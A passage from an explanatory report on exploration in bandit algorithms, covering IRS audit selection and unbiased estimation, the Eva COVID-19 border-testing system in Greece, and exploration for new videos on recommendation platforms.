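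All errors in the table are percentages of the true average. Bias is the error left after averaging over the runs, spread is the standard deviation between runs, and total error (the root mean squared error) combines the two. An audit counts as "no change" if it found less than $200.

| Rule | Revenue | Bias | Spread | Total error | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 21.5% | 36.5% |
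| UCB, small bonus | $42.4M | 15.3% | 9.4% | 20.9% | 38.6% |
| UCB, large bonus | $40.7M | 15.6% | 10.2% | 22.2% | 40.7% |
| Epsilon-greedy | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% | 10.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, first setting | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% | 34.2% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, second setting | $40.5M | 0.6% | 24.5% | 26.8% | 38.3% |
| Random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 13.1% | 53.1% |

(For random selection, the published total error is smaller than the spread, which shouldn't be possible, so one of the two figures is probably slightly off.)

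Greedy selection raised about $8,100 per audit, compared with $2,350 for random selection. This result fits the proofs that varied cases can make deliberate exploration unnecessary. New returns came in each year, and the random audits at the start had covered much of the population. Henderson and colleagues caution that greedy selection may not explore enough in a larger population.

The revenue intervals of all the rules except random selection overlap, partly because the researchers reported only settings whose intervals overlapped with the best. The overlap doesn't show that the rules raise equal amounts. Greedy raised $2.3 million more than epsilon-greedy, or about 5 percent, and that difference may well be real.

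The estimates for the whole population differ far more. A 16.4 percent error in the $542 billion of underreporting would be about $89 billion. Greedy selection can make such an error without losing revenue, because revenue depends only on which returns rank highest. If the forest overestimates every ordinary return by $200, the 600 most suspicious returns stay the same, but the population estimate will be almost $200 too high, when the true average was only about $1,000.

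Epsilon-greedy picked 10 percent of its audits at random. Those 60 audits a year cut the bias from 16.4 to 6.1 percent and halved the total error. Larger random shares reduced revenue, to $38.7 million at 20 percent and $33.1 million at 40 percent.

For the tax data, Henderson and colleagues give the size of the bias but not its direction. In their smaller test on census data, where the forest predicted people's incomes, the estimates from UCB, Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy were 7 to 13 percent too high. A likely reason is that these rules collect mostly high values, so the forest has too few ordinary cases to learn from and bases its predictions for them on unusually high ones.

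### What known chances of selection make possible

Propensity weighting lets an agency estimate the average extra tax owed without relying on a model's predictions, as long as every return has a known chance of selection. Suppose 1,000 people file returns. A model rates 100 as high-risk, and each of them owes an extra $5,000. Of the other 900, one in 20 owes an extra $10,000 and the rest owe nothing extra, an average of $500. The average over all 1,000 is $950.

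The agency randomly picks 50 high-risk returns and 10 others. On average it will find $250,000 among the first 50 and $5,000 among the other 10. Dividing the total by 60 gives $4,250 per return, which is far too high. But a high-risk return had a 1 in 2 chance of selection, so each one audited should count for two. The others had a chance of 1 in 90, so each should count for 90:

$$\frac{2 \times 250{,}000 + 90 \times 5{,}000}{1{,}000} = 950.$$

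This gives the right answer of $950 on average, but in any one year the estimate will be off by at least $450. About 60 percent of the time, none of the ten low-risk audits will find anything, and the estimate will be $500. About 32 percent of the time, one of them will find a $10,000 debt, which counts 90 times and brings the estimate to $1,400.

The agency could audit 30 returns of each kind instead. The standard deviation of its estimate would then fall from about $620 to $350, but the tax it finds would fall from an average of $255,000 to $165,000.

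Adaptive bin sampling, which Henderson and colleagues designed, lets an agency adjust this trade-off. With the first setting in the table, it works as follows each year:

1. The forest predicts the unreported tax on every return, and the agency audits the 480 returns with the highest predictions.
2. The algorithm rescales the predictions to run from 0 to 1 and gives each remaining return a score of $e^{5r}$, where $r$ is the rescaled prediction. A return at the top of the scale would score 148 times as much as one at the bottom.
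3. It sorts these returns into bins with similar scores. Every bin must hold at least 120 returns, so that no bin can run out during the next steps.
4. It gives each bin a probability in proportion to its average score, but never less than a minimum of 2.5 percent.
5. It draws a bin 120 times, and each time picks one return at random from that bin, never the same return twice.
6. Once the results are in, it estimates the population average and refits the forest to all the audits so far.

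Write $m$ for the number of random picks, here 120, $\pi_h$ for the probability of bin $h$ and $N_h$ for the number of returns in it. The chance of selection for a return $a$ in that bin is

$$p_a = \frac{m\,\pi_h}{N_h}.$$

For a bin with a probability of 10 percent and 2,000 returns, the chance is 0.6 percent, so each audited return counts for about 167. Leaving aside the weights that correct for the research program's own sampling, the estimate is

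$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\left( \sum_{a \in G} r_a + \sum_{a \in R} \frac{r_a}{p_a} \right),$$

where $r_a$ is the unreported tax on return $a$, $N$ is the number of returns in the population, $G$ is the set of 480 top picks and $R$ the set of 120 random ones. A return outside $G$ contributes $r_a/p_a$ with probability $p_a$ and otherwise nothing, so its expected contribution is $p_a \times r_a/p_a = r_a$, which is exactly right. Errors in the forest's predictions lower the revenue and can widen the spread, but they can't bias the estimate.

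This argument fails for greedy selection and UCB, because once the data are fixed, each return's chance of selection is either 0 or 1. Thompson sampling chooses at random, but the chances of selection are hard to calculate. Henderson and colleagues tried to estimate them in the census test by simulating each round of choices 1,000 times, and about 75 percent of the estimates were zero.

### Unbiased but imprecise

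Adaptive bin sampling nearly eliminated the bias, but its estimates varied so much that its total error was larger than that of greedy selection and about three times that of epsilon-greedy. An agency that wanted the most accurate estimate for a single year would do better with epsilon-greedy and the forest. But Henderson and colleagues consider such estimates unacceptable for many public uses, because their bias is not guaranteed to stay small. Federal guidelines have required unbiased estimates of improper payments, and the IRS treats unbiasedness as a priority.

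Unbiased estimates become more attractive as data accumulate, because random errors average out and a constant bias doesn't. If errors in different years are independent, a four-year average from adaptive bin sampling would be more accurate than one from greedy selection. The average would have to cover about 25 years to be more accurate than one from epsilon-greedy, or 15 years with the second setting. Larger samples would help much sooner, since with 15,000 audits a year instead of 600, divided in the same proportions, the spread would fall to about a fifth of its current size, or 6 percent.

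A simpler unbiased method is to run epsilon-greedy and estimate the average from its 60 random audits alone. This raised $41.3 million with a spread of 37.4 percent, so adaptive bin sampling did somewhat better on both measures. However, the comparison may make adaptive bin sampling look better than it is. The researchers tried up to 480 combinations of settings for it and only eight for UCB. They chose the settings using five separate random subsets, but those came from the same audits as the subsets in the final test.

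Adaptive bin sampling also estimates the current average without using data from earlier years, while the forest can learn from all of them. Henderson and colleagues suggest that combining the two could reduce the spread without bringing back the bias.

### Why simple averages go wrong

If early results influence which returns an agency audits later, it needs to weight its results, even when it is only averaging them for each type of return. Suppose half of all restaurants' returns are wrong, and half of all garages' returns are too. The agency audits one of each. It then audits another return from whichever kind of business had the worse result, or from a restaurant if there is a tie.

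If the first restaurant's return is wrong, the agency will always audit a second restaurant, and the average of the two results will be 75 percent in expectation. If the first return is correct, the agency audits a second restaurant only if the garage's return was correct too, and the expected average is then 25 percent. Otherwise the estimate stays at zero. Overall, the expected estimate for restaurants is

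$$0.5 \times 75\% + 0.25 \times 25\% + 0.25 \times 0\% \approx 44\%,$$

although the true rate is 50 percent. The same is true of garages.

This is the asymmetry that keeps greedy learners stuck: lucky starts correct themselves, while unlucky ones tend to persist. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that it makes the simple average too low for every option under greedy, epsilon-greedy and UCB rules. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for the size of the error. If $\hat\mu_k$ is the average for option $k$, $\mu_k$ its true mean and $N_k$ its number of trials, then

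$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_k] - \mu_k = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\mu_k, N_k)}{\mathbb{E}[N_k]}.$$

The average is too low whenever better results go together with more trials.

Shin and colleagues also show that the error can go the other way. If the analyst looks only at the option with the highest average, that average is likely to be too high, because the option came first partly by luck. Stopping after a good result has a similar effect. If half of all restaurant returns were wrong, an agency that audited restaurants until it found the first wrong return would on average estimate the error rate at 69 percent. An analyst who knows only that a bandit algorithm collected the data therefore can't tell whether an average is too high or too low.

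Exploration reduces the downward bias. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, the bias practically disappeared in long runs under epsilon-greedy, but remained after 1,000 rounds under greedy learning. In short runs, propensity weighting removed the bias, but its squared errors were 2.4 to 4 times those of simple averages. A method that models the selection rule removed 82 to 98 percent of the bias and also lowered the squared error, but it requires exact knowledge of the rule and a learner that adds random noise to its choices.

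### The same weights inside the learner

Adaptive bin sampling uses its weights to estimate the population average, but not to decide which returns to audit. *Balanced bandits* also use such weights in making their choices. An ordinary linear bandit fits a regression for each option and counts every past case equally, so the kinds of cases it has tried most often dominate the fit. Dimakopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Linear Contextual Bandits*, instead give each past case the weight

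$$w = \frac{1}{\max(\gamma,\, p)},$$

where $p$ is the probability that a case with those features would receive the option it did. The threshold $\gamma$ stops a single unlikely case from dominating the regression. If it is 0.1, no case counts more than ten times.

The first 50 cases in this test were deliberately unrepresentative. Each case had two features, which usually ranged from about −2 to 2, but in these 50 both were close to −1. For such cases, option C earns about 2 and option A earns almost nothing. When both features equal 1, option A earns 4 and option C loses 2. A learner therefore starts with good evidence that A is bad, all of it from one small region, and has to discover that A is the best choice elsewhere.

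The researchers ran the test with regressions that could fit the true curves and with regressions limited to straight lines. The table shows how often, within 10,000 cases, each method found the best rule its regression could express.

| Method | Curves, ordinary | Curves, balanced | Straight lines, ordinary | Straight lines, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 84% | 92% | 39% | 58% |
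| UCB | 51% | 79% | 29% | 30% |

Thompson sampling spreads its choices, so it tries A on a few cases outside the starting region, and balancing gives those cases more weight. UCB assigns whole regions to a single option, so there are fewer such cases to weight. UCB's probability of choosing each option is also either 0 or 1, and Dimakopoulou and colleagues replaced these probabilities with estimates of how often similar cases had received each option. When the regression had the wrong form, balancing hardly helped UCB.

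The balanced versions also tended to have lower regret on 300 public datasets. Those datasets are a fairly easy test of the weights, since the cases arrive in random order and 210 of the datasets contain at most 1,000 cases. A longer version of the paper, *Estimation Considerations in Contextual Bandits* (Dimakopoulou, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), adds that keeping the selection rule simple at first can help. Complicated rules make the early data harder to correct, especially if they depend on features that predict the outcome but have little effect on which option is best.

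### An exploration bonus that follows noise

In the audit study, UCB audited people with incomes over $1 million significantly more often than greedy selection did, but it raised no more money and its population estimate was hardly better. Its bonus depended on how much the trees in the forest disagreed about a return. Trees disagree about unfamiliar returns, but also where the amounts owed vary widely, so the bonus mixed uncertainty that more audits could reduce with random variation in what people owe.

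Suppose every small landlord owes $3,000. Among executives, one in ten owes $20,000 and the others owe nothing, so the average is $2,000 and the standard deviation is $6,000. If each tree bases its prediction on about five similar returns, the trees' predictions for executives will have a standard deviation of about $6,000/√5, or $2,700. With a bonus of one standard deviation, executives score about $4,700 and landlords $3,000, so the agency audits executives and collects an average of $1,000 less per audit than it would from landlords. After 1,000 audits, it could calculate the executives' average to within about $190. But if the trees keep splitting the larger dataset into groups of five, their predictions will vary almost as much as before, and the bonus will hardly shrink.

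Henderson and colleagues found this pattern of uneven noise in all their models. They suggest that uncertainty is high at high incomes because there are fewer high-income returns, the 500 entries may lack information that would predict evasion by the rich, and even the research audits may miss some of that evasion. More audits of the same kind would solve only the shortage of returns. When the researchers made the bonus ten times as large, revenue fell from $42.4 million to $40.7 million and the population estimate didn't improve.

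The résumé-screening bonus avoided this problem because it depended only on applicants' features, not on outcomes. The result also doesn't show that UCB is generally a poor method. In the census test, UCB earned more than both adaptive bin sampling and Thompson sampling. Henderson and colleagues attribute this to the more stable data.

### Audits that find nothing

*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) points out that audits can be slow, stressful and expensive, and can delay refunds that low-income taxpayers may need for rent or health care. The no-change rate roughly measures how often an agency imposes this burden without finding anything to correct.

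Over nine years, random selection would have led to about 2,870 no-change audits out of 5,400, compared with 1,970 for greedy selection. Epsilon-greedy led to about 100 more than greedy selection. That is a modest increase for halving the error of the population estimate, although those 100 people get no direct benefit. The rules that raised more money also tended to audit people with higher incomes, so targeting shifted some of the burden of audits away from poorer taxpayers.

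Random audits may also deter evasion. If people could work out that the IRS never audits returns like theirs, some would stop reporting all their income. Under adaptive bin sampling, every return has some chance of an audit. Henderson and colleagues didn't model how taxpayers would respond, so their revenue figures leave out any deterrent effect.

An audit that ends with no change doesn't prove that the taxpayer paid everything they owed. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that adjusting for evasion that examiners miss raises the estimate of individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion. These misses cause label bias, which known selection probabilities don't correct. Adaptive bin sampling gives an unbiased estimate of what examiners would find if they audited everyone, which may be only about half of the true underreporting. If examiners miss more evasion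 on high-income returns, the study also understates the value of auditing them.

### What the IRS has done since

Henderson and colleagues wrote that the IRS was using this and related research to improve its selection methods, but would not directly use any model from the study. The agency had already begun to experiment with its random audits. In the 2019 filing season it chose 4,000 returns for research audits with a new AI-based method and another 4,000 with the traditional one, according to FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models*. The next year it chose the whole sample of about 1,500 with AI, and in 2021 it drew 4,000 returns from two different AI samples. GAO criticised the agency for not fully documenting the models' variables or who was responsible for each step, and the IRS then drafted a memo and updated its technical records.

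The IRS has tried to choose operational audits without learning from past selections. TIGTA reviewed IRS models for individuals, mid-sized companies and large partnerships, all trained on current returns without audit results. The model for individuals learns how the entries on a return usually relate to one another and is used to find signs of errors. This avoids selective labels, because every return is available for training. But without audit results, the model can't learn which unusual returns are wrong.

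TIGTA recommended using past results to refine the models, and the audit study by Henderson and colleagues supports this. The audits their random forest selected raised $1.3 million to $6.2 million less when they trained it only on randomly chosen audits than when they also trained it on targeted ones. They warn that targeted audits can make biases worse unless the IRS corrects for how it selected them.

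The IRS agreed to TIGTA's recommendations but said some depended on staffing and new Treasury guidance. At the time of the review, the agency had no process for checking whether its models did better than the methods they replaced. It has kept adding new models. *Money* reports that the IRS paid the software company Palantir $1.8 million under a contract to test three AI models for selecting cases. By June 2025 the agency had 126 active uses of AI, up from 10 in August 2022, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). More than half were too sensitive for public reporting or exempt from it as research, so outsiders can't check how much the agency now explores.

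## Testing travellers for COVID-19 at the Greek border

The simulated tax agency could learn from audits several years old, but Greek officials estimating which travellers were likely to carry COVID-19 in the summer of 2020 could use only about two weeks of test results, because infection rates abroad changed so quickly. They could test roughly one arriving household in six. From 6 August to 1 November, a system called Eva chose whom to test at all 40 of the country's points of entry, and it deliberately used some tests on groups for which it had little data.

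Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they built Eva with the Greek government. They estimate that at the height of the season it caught almost twice as many infected travellers as random testing would have. It is much less clear how much of that gain came from exploration. (Hamsa Bastani, the lead author, had earlier helped to make the case against deliberate exploration. That theory assumes that the quantities the learner estimates stay the same, and infection rates don't.)

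### Few infections and late results

Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its country and region of origin, one member's age group and gender, and the port of entry. In August and September, Eva processed about 42,000 forms a day, and Greece carried out about 5,400 tests a day. Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta report in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health* that only one or two travellers in 1,000 tested positive over the summer. At that rate, a day's tests would find between five and eleven infections, which Eva had to use to estimate the risk for some 170 countries and over 17,000 regions.

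The laboratories took 24 to 48 hours to return a result. Some remote ports also had unreliable internet connections, so Eva had to choose all of a day's tests at the start of the day. It allocated thousands of tests at a time before seeing any of their results.

Eva used only the latest 14 days of available results, but even a window of this length lags behind a sudden change. Suppose the infection rate among travellers from one country jumps from 0.1 to 1 percent, and Greece tests the same number of them every day. Nine days later, the window holds seven days of results from before the jump and seven from after it. Their average is 0.55 percent, just over half the true rate. A shorter window would react faster but contain fewer tests.

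### Pooling results across types of traveller

Eva first sorted travellers into types, starting with one type per country. Once a week it ran a lasso regression, which sets most coefficients to exactly zero, to look for regions, age groups or genders with more infections than the country's estimate implied. For example, if Madrid stood out, Eva split Spain into "Madrid" and "the rest of Spain". Eva found only a handful of such regions and never an age group or gender, probably because one form covered a whole household. A region that sends few travellers seldom has enough positive tests to stand out, so its travellers usually get the same estimate as the rest of their country.

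Greece also tested too few travellers from many countries to estimate each country's infection rate reliably from its own tests. In *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues used two weeks of data from late August to check how accurate the raw share of positive tests was as an estimate for each country. The typical error was at least 1.8 percentage points, nine times the typical infection rate of 0.2 percent, so guessing zero for every country would have been more accurate.

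Eva therefore used *empirical Bayes*, a method that pulls each type's estimate towards the average for similar types. Write $n_k$ for the number of recent tests of type $k$, $x_k$ for the number of positives and $m$ for the average rate across types. The estimate is

$$\hat r_k = \frac{S}{S+n_k}\, m + \frac{n_k}{S+n_k} \cdot \frac{x_k}{n_k},$$

where $S$ sets the strength of the pull. A traditional Bayesian analyst would choose $m$ and $S$ from prior knowledge, but empirical Bayes calculates them from the test results. If the types differ widely, $S$ is small and each type's own results count for more. Eva calculated both numbers separately for countries under different travel restrictions.

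For illustration, let $m$ be 0.2 percent and $S$ be 450:

| Tests | Positives | Raw rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0% | 0.18% |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 0.38% |
| 4,550 | 18 | 0.40% | 0.38% |
| 4,550 | 91 | 2% | 1.84% |

With 50 tests, a type's own results get a weight of 10 percent, so a single positive raises the pooled estimate from 0.18 to 0.38 percent, while the raw rate rises from 0 to 2 percent. The weight increases to 91 percent with 4,550 tests, which keeps the pooled estimate close to the raw rate.

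Pooling reduces the average error, but it can hide a rare type of traveller with a high infection rate. If that type's true rate is 1 percent, 50 tests will find no infections about 60 percent of the time. The pooled estimate is then 0.18 percent, slightly below average, and only more tests of that type can correct it.

Bastani and colleagues also tried gradient boosting, a more flexible method that combines many small decision trees. When they added one invented positive case from one country to about 67,000 real records, the estimate for a second country fell by 81 percent and the estimate for a third rose sixfold. Officials also used these estimates to decide on travel restrictions, so they needed figures that were free of unexplained jumps.

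### Dividing up the day's tests

Eva ranked the types by an *optimistic Gittins index*, which plays the same role as the sum of estimate and exploration bonus in UCB. The index is the infection rate that a fully understood type would need in order to be equally worth testing. If $R$ is the type's uncertain infection rate and $\gamma$ is the weight on future benefits, the index $\lambda$ solves

$$\lambda = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[R] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\max(R, \lambda)].$$

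The second term raises the index when a type's risk is uncertain, because Greece can test more of these travellers if the type turns out to be riskier than $\lambda$ and switch to others if it turns out to be safer. Two types in the table have an estimate of 0.38 percent. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, the index is about 0.67 percent for the type with 50 tests and 0.46 percent for the one with 4,550, so Eva would test the less-tested type first.

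How much Eva explored depended on the designers' choices as well as the formula. Before each day's allocation, Eva increased the uncertainty in its estimates beyond what the data implied, in case the estimates were out of date. The designers set the size of this increase so that every type with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests every two weeks, roughly the number needed to tell a rate of 0.5 percent from one of 0.1 percent. At the higher rate, 500 tests find 2.5 infections on average, compared with 0.5 at the lower rate.

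Delayed results created another problem. An ordinary bandit algorithm tests the type with the highest index, gets the result and recalculates. If no results arrive for two days, the same type keeps the highest index and can be given thousands of tests. Eva therefore treated each test it assigned as if the expected result had already come back. For a type with an estimate of 0.38 percent, it added 0.0038 positives and 0.9962 negatives to the data for each test. This left the estimate unchanged but reduced the uncertainty, so the type's index fell and another type could overtake it. Eva did the same for tests still in the laboratories.

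Bastani and colleagues use data from 1 September to show how much this adjustment mattered. Without it, the algorithm would have tested over half of the travellers from a country with an estimated 0.54 infections per 1,000, and only about 30 percent of those from a country with 2.89. With it, the algorithm tested nearly everyone from the riskier country and very few from the safer one. On a typical day, Eva tested almost all travellers of the highest-risk types and a few of every other type. Some of the designers' Greek partners at first thought these few tests were a waste. Charts with wide confidence intervals helped persuade them that a type that looked safe might not be.

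### Random testing and published case figures

Bastani and colleagues compared Eva with random testing, which Greece had originally planned, and with three rules based on countries' published statistics. Under those rules, a traveller's chance of a test was proportional to their country's cases per person, deaths per person or share of positive tests. The table shows the infections each rule would have found, as a percentage of those Eva found with the same number of tests. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

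| Rule | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 54.1 ± 8.7 | 73.5 ± 11.0 |
| Cases per person | 69.0 ± 9.4 | 91.5 ± 11.7 |
| Deaths per person | 72.7 ± 10.6 | 88.8 ± 10.5 |
| Share of positive tests | 79.7 ± 9.3 | 87.1 ± 10.4 |

At the peak, when Greece tested 16.7 percent of households, random testing would have needed 85 percent more tests to catch as many infected travellers as Eva. If random testing caught the same share of infected travellers as the share of households it tested, Eva caught about 31 percent and the rest entered undetected. Eva's lead shrank in October because fewer people travelled and Greece could test a larger share of them, which left less to gain from targeting. Eva's October lead over the rules based on published figures was also small enough to be due to chance.

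The estimates for the other rules come from propensity weighting. This method is more reliable here than in the hiring study because Eva chose travellers at random within each type. Border agents picked only 0.6 percent of arrivals at their own discretion, and the researchers excluded those. The evaluation was possible because exploration gave every type some tests.

The comparison favours the published figures by using data that countries had later corrected. But it may also favour Eva, because the rival rules spread their tests in proportion to risk, while Eva tested nearly everyone in the riskiest types. Part of Eva's lead may come from concentrating its tests more. Bastani and colleagues argue that spreading tests usually works better when the figures are noisy.

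The researchers also tested whether a better formula could have made the published figures useful. They trained models on those figures to predict which countries' travellers had an infection rate above 0.5 percent by Eva's estimate. Given one country above that threshold and one below it, the models ranked the two correctly only 50 to 52 percent of the time. Adding each country's identity raised this to 62 percent. One reason for the poor predictions may be that published cases most often lagged behind infections among travellers by about nine days. Another is that each country's figures depend on whom it tests, and people who go on holiday are probably younger, wealthier and more willing to take risks than people tested at home. Eva's advantage over rules based on published figures therefore shows the value of collecting data on the travellers themselves, which a greedy system would also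 have done.

### What exploration cost and what it may have gained

Bastani and colleagues measured how much Eva explored by comparing its choices with those of a greedy rule that used Eva's estimates for the same day. After a surge in mid-August, when Greece tightened the rules for several countries at once, about 40 percent of Eva's tests went to travellers whom the greedy rule would not have picked. The average estimated infection rate among the travellers Eva tested was about 20 percent lower than under the greedy rule. By these estimates, the greedy rule could have found about 25 percent more infections on any one day.

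That may overstate the loss from exploration. The comparison ranks all of the day's arrivals together, so some of the 40 percent may reflect spare capacity at a particular port instead of exploration. More importantly, the greedy rule benefits from data that Eva's exploration had collected. A system that had been greedy since August would have had no recent tests of many types of traveller. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that always investigating the likeliest insurance frauds can likewise keep a model from learning the true pattern. Bastani and colleagues don't estimate how many infections a greedy Eva would have caught over the season, which would be difficult because its choices would have depended on earlier results that nobody collected.

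Pooling would have partly protected a greedy version of Eva from the unlucky low estimates that can last forever in the greedy learners described earlier. Once a type's last results are over two weeks old, $n_k$ is zero and its estimate returns to the average. But if the average is too low for the type to be tested, the system won't detect a rise in that type's infections.

The most direct evidence on this comes from a simulation in *Reconciling Risk Allocation and Prevalence Estimation in Public Health Using Batched Bandits* (Chugg and Ho, 2021). An agency divides a limited number of tests among neighbourhoods while a disease spreads at a different speed in each, and testing slows the spread. At most testing budgets, a nearly greedy rule, which used 1 percent of its tests to explore, led to more infections than random testing because it missed neighbourhoods where infections were rising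 fast. Thompson sampling was among the best rules, and its advantage grew with the number of neighbourhoods and tests.

Greedy selection easily beat random selection in the tax audit study, which Chugg also worked on, but the random audits from that study's first two years stayed useful. In the epidemic simulation, each result counted half as much after every round, so the nearly greedy rule soon had almost no information about places it had stopped testing. The rule also couldn't pool results across neighbourhoods the way Eva did across types, so the simulation probably exaggerates how badly a greedy Eva would have done.

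Exploration can be less useful when conditions change quickly, because information can expire before anyone uses it. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) gives the example of choosing between two coins that pay a dollar for heads. The first lands heads 99 percent of the time. The second always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability, but after each round there is a 99 percent chance that someone replaces it with a new coin of the same sort. Thompson sampling keeps trying the second coin and earns at most 75 cents per round, compared with 99 cents for always tossing the first, because what it learns about the second coin is almost always out of date by the next toss. Infection rates change more slowly than that, but Eva's designers had a similar concern, and its index counted the benefits of exploration only one day ahead.

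Exploration may also have helped by improving the accuracy of the estimates Greece used to decide which countries' travellers needed a negative test before arrival. These estimates let Greece impose the rule nine days earlier than published figures would have allowed. Bastani and colleagues estimate that the earlier start kept out additional infected travellers, equal to 6.7 percent of the number Eva caught at the peak, but they can't say how much of that depended on the exploratory tests. *Molecular Epidemiology of SARS-CoV-2 in Greece*, a study of virus genomes, found that imported infections stayed low through the tourist season, but Greece was also restricting travel from high-risk countries.

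A field trial could compare exploring and greedy systems directly. Rayo, Faulkner and colleagues (2023), in *Using Bandit Algorithms to Maximize SARS-CoV-2 Case-Finding*, used Thompson sampling to choose sites for mobile testing in Columbus, Ohio. They held 16 testing events with about 25 tests each, and the algorithm chose the sites only in the last two weeks. The study showed that staff could move testing to the sites an algorithm chose. The researchers say that finding out whether the algorithm catches more infections would take a large trial that randomly assigns whole communities to different methods.

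## Recommending new and rarely shown videos

Live trials are much easier on a video platform, which can randomly assign millions of users to different recommendation rules and compare the results within a week. Much of the live randomised evidence on exploration therefore comes from recommender systems, which choose what each user sees next. In these tests, well-targeted exploration helped more new videos find an audience. The gains for viewers are smaller and harder to attribute to exploration.

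### How old videos keep new ones hidden

A recommender predicts how likely a user is to watch, like or share each video and shows the ones with the highest predictions. Only those videos produce new data. A video's past popularity predicts its future popularity well, so models come to depend on it. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies recommendations at Pinterest, where users save and share images and videos. It reports that ranking models tend to underestimate engagement with new content and overestimate it for old content. New content then gets fewer impressions (times shown to a user), so the next model has even less data on it.

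It also takes many impressions to judge a video. Only about 1 percent of recommendations on Facebook Reels lead to a like, according to *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (Jeon, Lyu and colleagues, 2024). A video with that like rate has a 37 percent chance of getting no likes in its first 100 impressions, and a greedy system may then stop showing it.

A better recommender doesn't necessarily give new or rarely shown videos more views. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a new recommender at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The recommender increased the time users spent in the company's two apps, but it cut views of "cold-start" videos, those with little or no history, by 44.7 percent in one app and 36.7 percent in the other.

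### Why an ordinary test misses the benefit

Platforms usually test a change by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. This test works badly for exploration, because both groups watch videos from the same catalogue. Suppose exploration reduces the test group's viewing time by 1 percent, because some of the unfamiliar videos are poor, while the good videos it discovers add 0.5 percent to everyone's viewing. The test group ends up 0.5 percent below its old level and the control group 0.5 percent above it. The measured effect would be a 1 percent loss however valuable the discoveries were.

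In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, first posted in 2023, Su and colleagues at Google noted that ordinary tests of exploration often find no gain in engagement, or even a loss. They proposed measuring how exploration changes the number of videos that find an audience, and then how having more such videos affects users in the long run.

To measure the first effect, a platform has to split the videos as well as the users. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this at Kwai, a short-video app with over 100 million users, in *Creator-Side Recommender System*. They divided creators and users between a test group and a control group in the same proportions, and showed users only videos by creators in their own group. This kept the test group's discoveries out of the control group, so the researchers could compare how many videos succeeded in each.

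Chen and colleagues' system picked 200 users for every new video, favouring those it expected to like it or comment on it. In the first seven-day test, 11.7 percent more new videos reached 1,000 impressions than under a system that already favoured little-seen videos. If the gains from four later versions multiply, the total is about 26 percent. The new system supplied at most 200 of each video's 1,000 impressions, and the ordinary recommender supplied the rest. The early trials evidently changed the ordinary recommender's estimates, though the test doesn't show whether those estimates became more accurate. By the end of a 21-day test, 2.9 percent more creators were posting each day. Chen and colleagues report no fall in users' viewing time or in the number of daily users, but they don't report a gain.

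### The cost of splitting the catalogue

Pinterest decided against this design. Gudmundsson and colleagues argue that dividing all of the site's content consistently across search and recommendations would take too many resources. A test on a few percent of users would also limit those users to a few percent of the content, so it couldn't measure how people respond to the full site.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured that second problem at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. They gave two groups of viewers the same recommendation policy but different catalogues of new and little-known posts. One group could see such posts from 70 percent of creators, the other from 10 percent. Viewers with the smaller catalogue spent 12.3 percent less time on these posts and watched 19 percent fewer of them to the end. In a real test both groups would have equally small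 catalogues, so most of this loss would cancel out. But the researchers would still be measuring exploration with a smaller catalogue than the one they plan to use it on.

A second experiment at Snap gives an idea of what a larger catalogue is worth to viewers. Shen and colleagues hid a random 10 percent of all content from each person in one group. Total viewing time fell by 1.2 percent, with a margin of error of 0.7 points. Hiding 5 percent had no detectable effect. The loss is small because people watch only the best matches, and the next-best video is usually almost as good. In the researchers' model, a viewer who keeps a share $p$ of the catalogue loses

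$$L(p) = 1 - p^{1/\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is larger when outstanding matches are less far ahead of the others. The first experiment gave an $\alpha$ of about 15 for viewing time, which implies a loss of 0.7 percent when $p$ is 90 percent. By the same formula, a catalogue 10 percent larger would add only about 0.6 percent. Exploration could therefore help many more videos to succeed while viewers hardly noticed.

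Pinterest tracks the long-term value differently. One group of users sees only content that predates the experiment. The other group also sees new content, but Pinterest removes an equal amount of content at random to keep the two catalogues the same size. Gudmundsson and colleagues report that the long-term gain in retention outweighed the short-term harm from exploration. From 2024 to 2025, new content's contribution to successful sessions grew by 24 percent in North America and 49 percent elsewhere. These figures measure the value of new content, and exploration is only one possible reason for the increase. Pinterest was also correcting its models' bias against new content, and the content itself may have improved.

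### Uncertainty from a network's last layer

A simple exploration bonus for videos depends only on the number of impressions. Pinterest has used

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1 + \beta \times \text{impressions}}},$$

where $\alpha$ now sets the size of the bonus and $\beta$ how fast it shrinks. If $\beta$ is 0.01, the bonus halves after 300 impressions and falls to a tenth after 9,900. Every unseen video gets the same bonus, even if the platform already knows thousands of very similar ones.

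A *neural linear bandit*, which Su and colleagues used at Google, takes similarity into account. The platform first trains its neural network as usual. The network's last hidden layer represents a user and a video as a list of numbers, $\phi(x)$, and the prediction is roughly a weighted sum of those numbers. The platform can therefore treat this last step as an ordinary linear regression on $\phi(x)$, whose uncertainty has a simple formula, and ignore the uncertainty in the earlier layers.

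Next, the platform records which combinations of these numbers the data cover:

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top + \lambda I,$$

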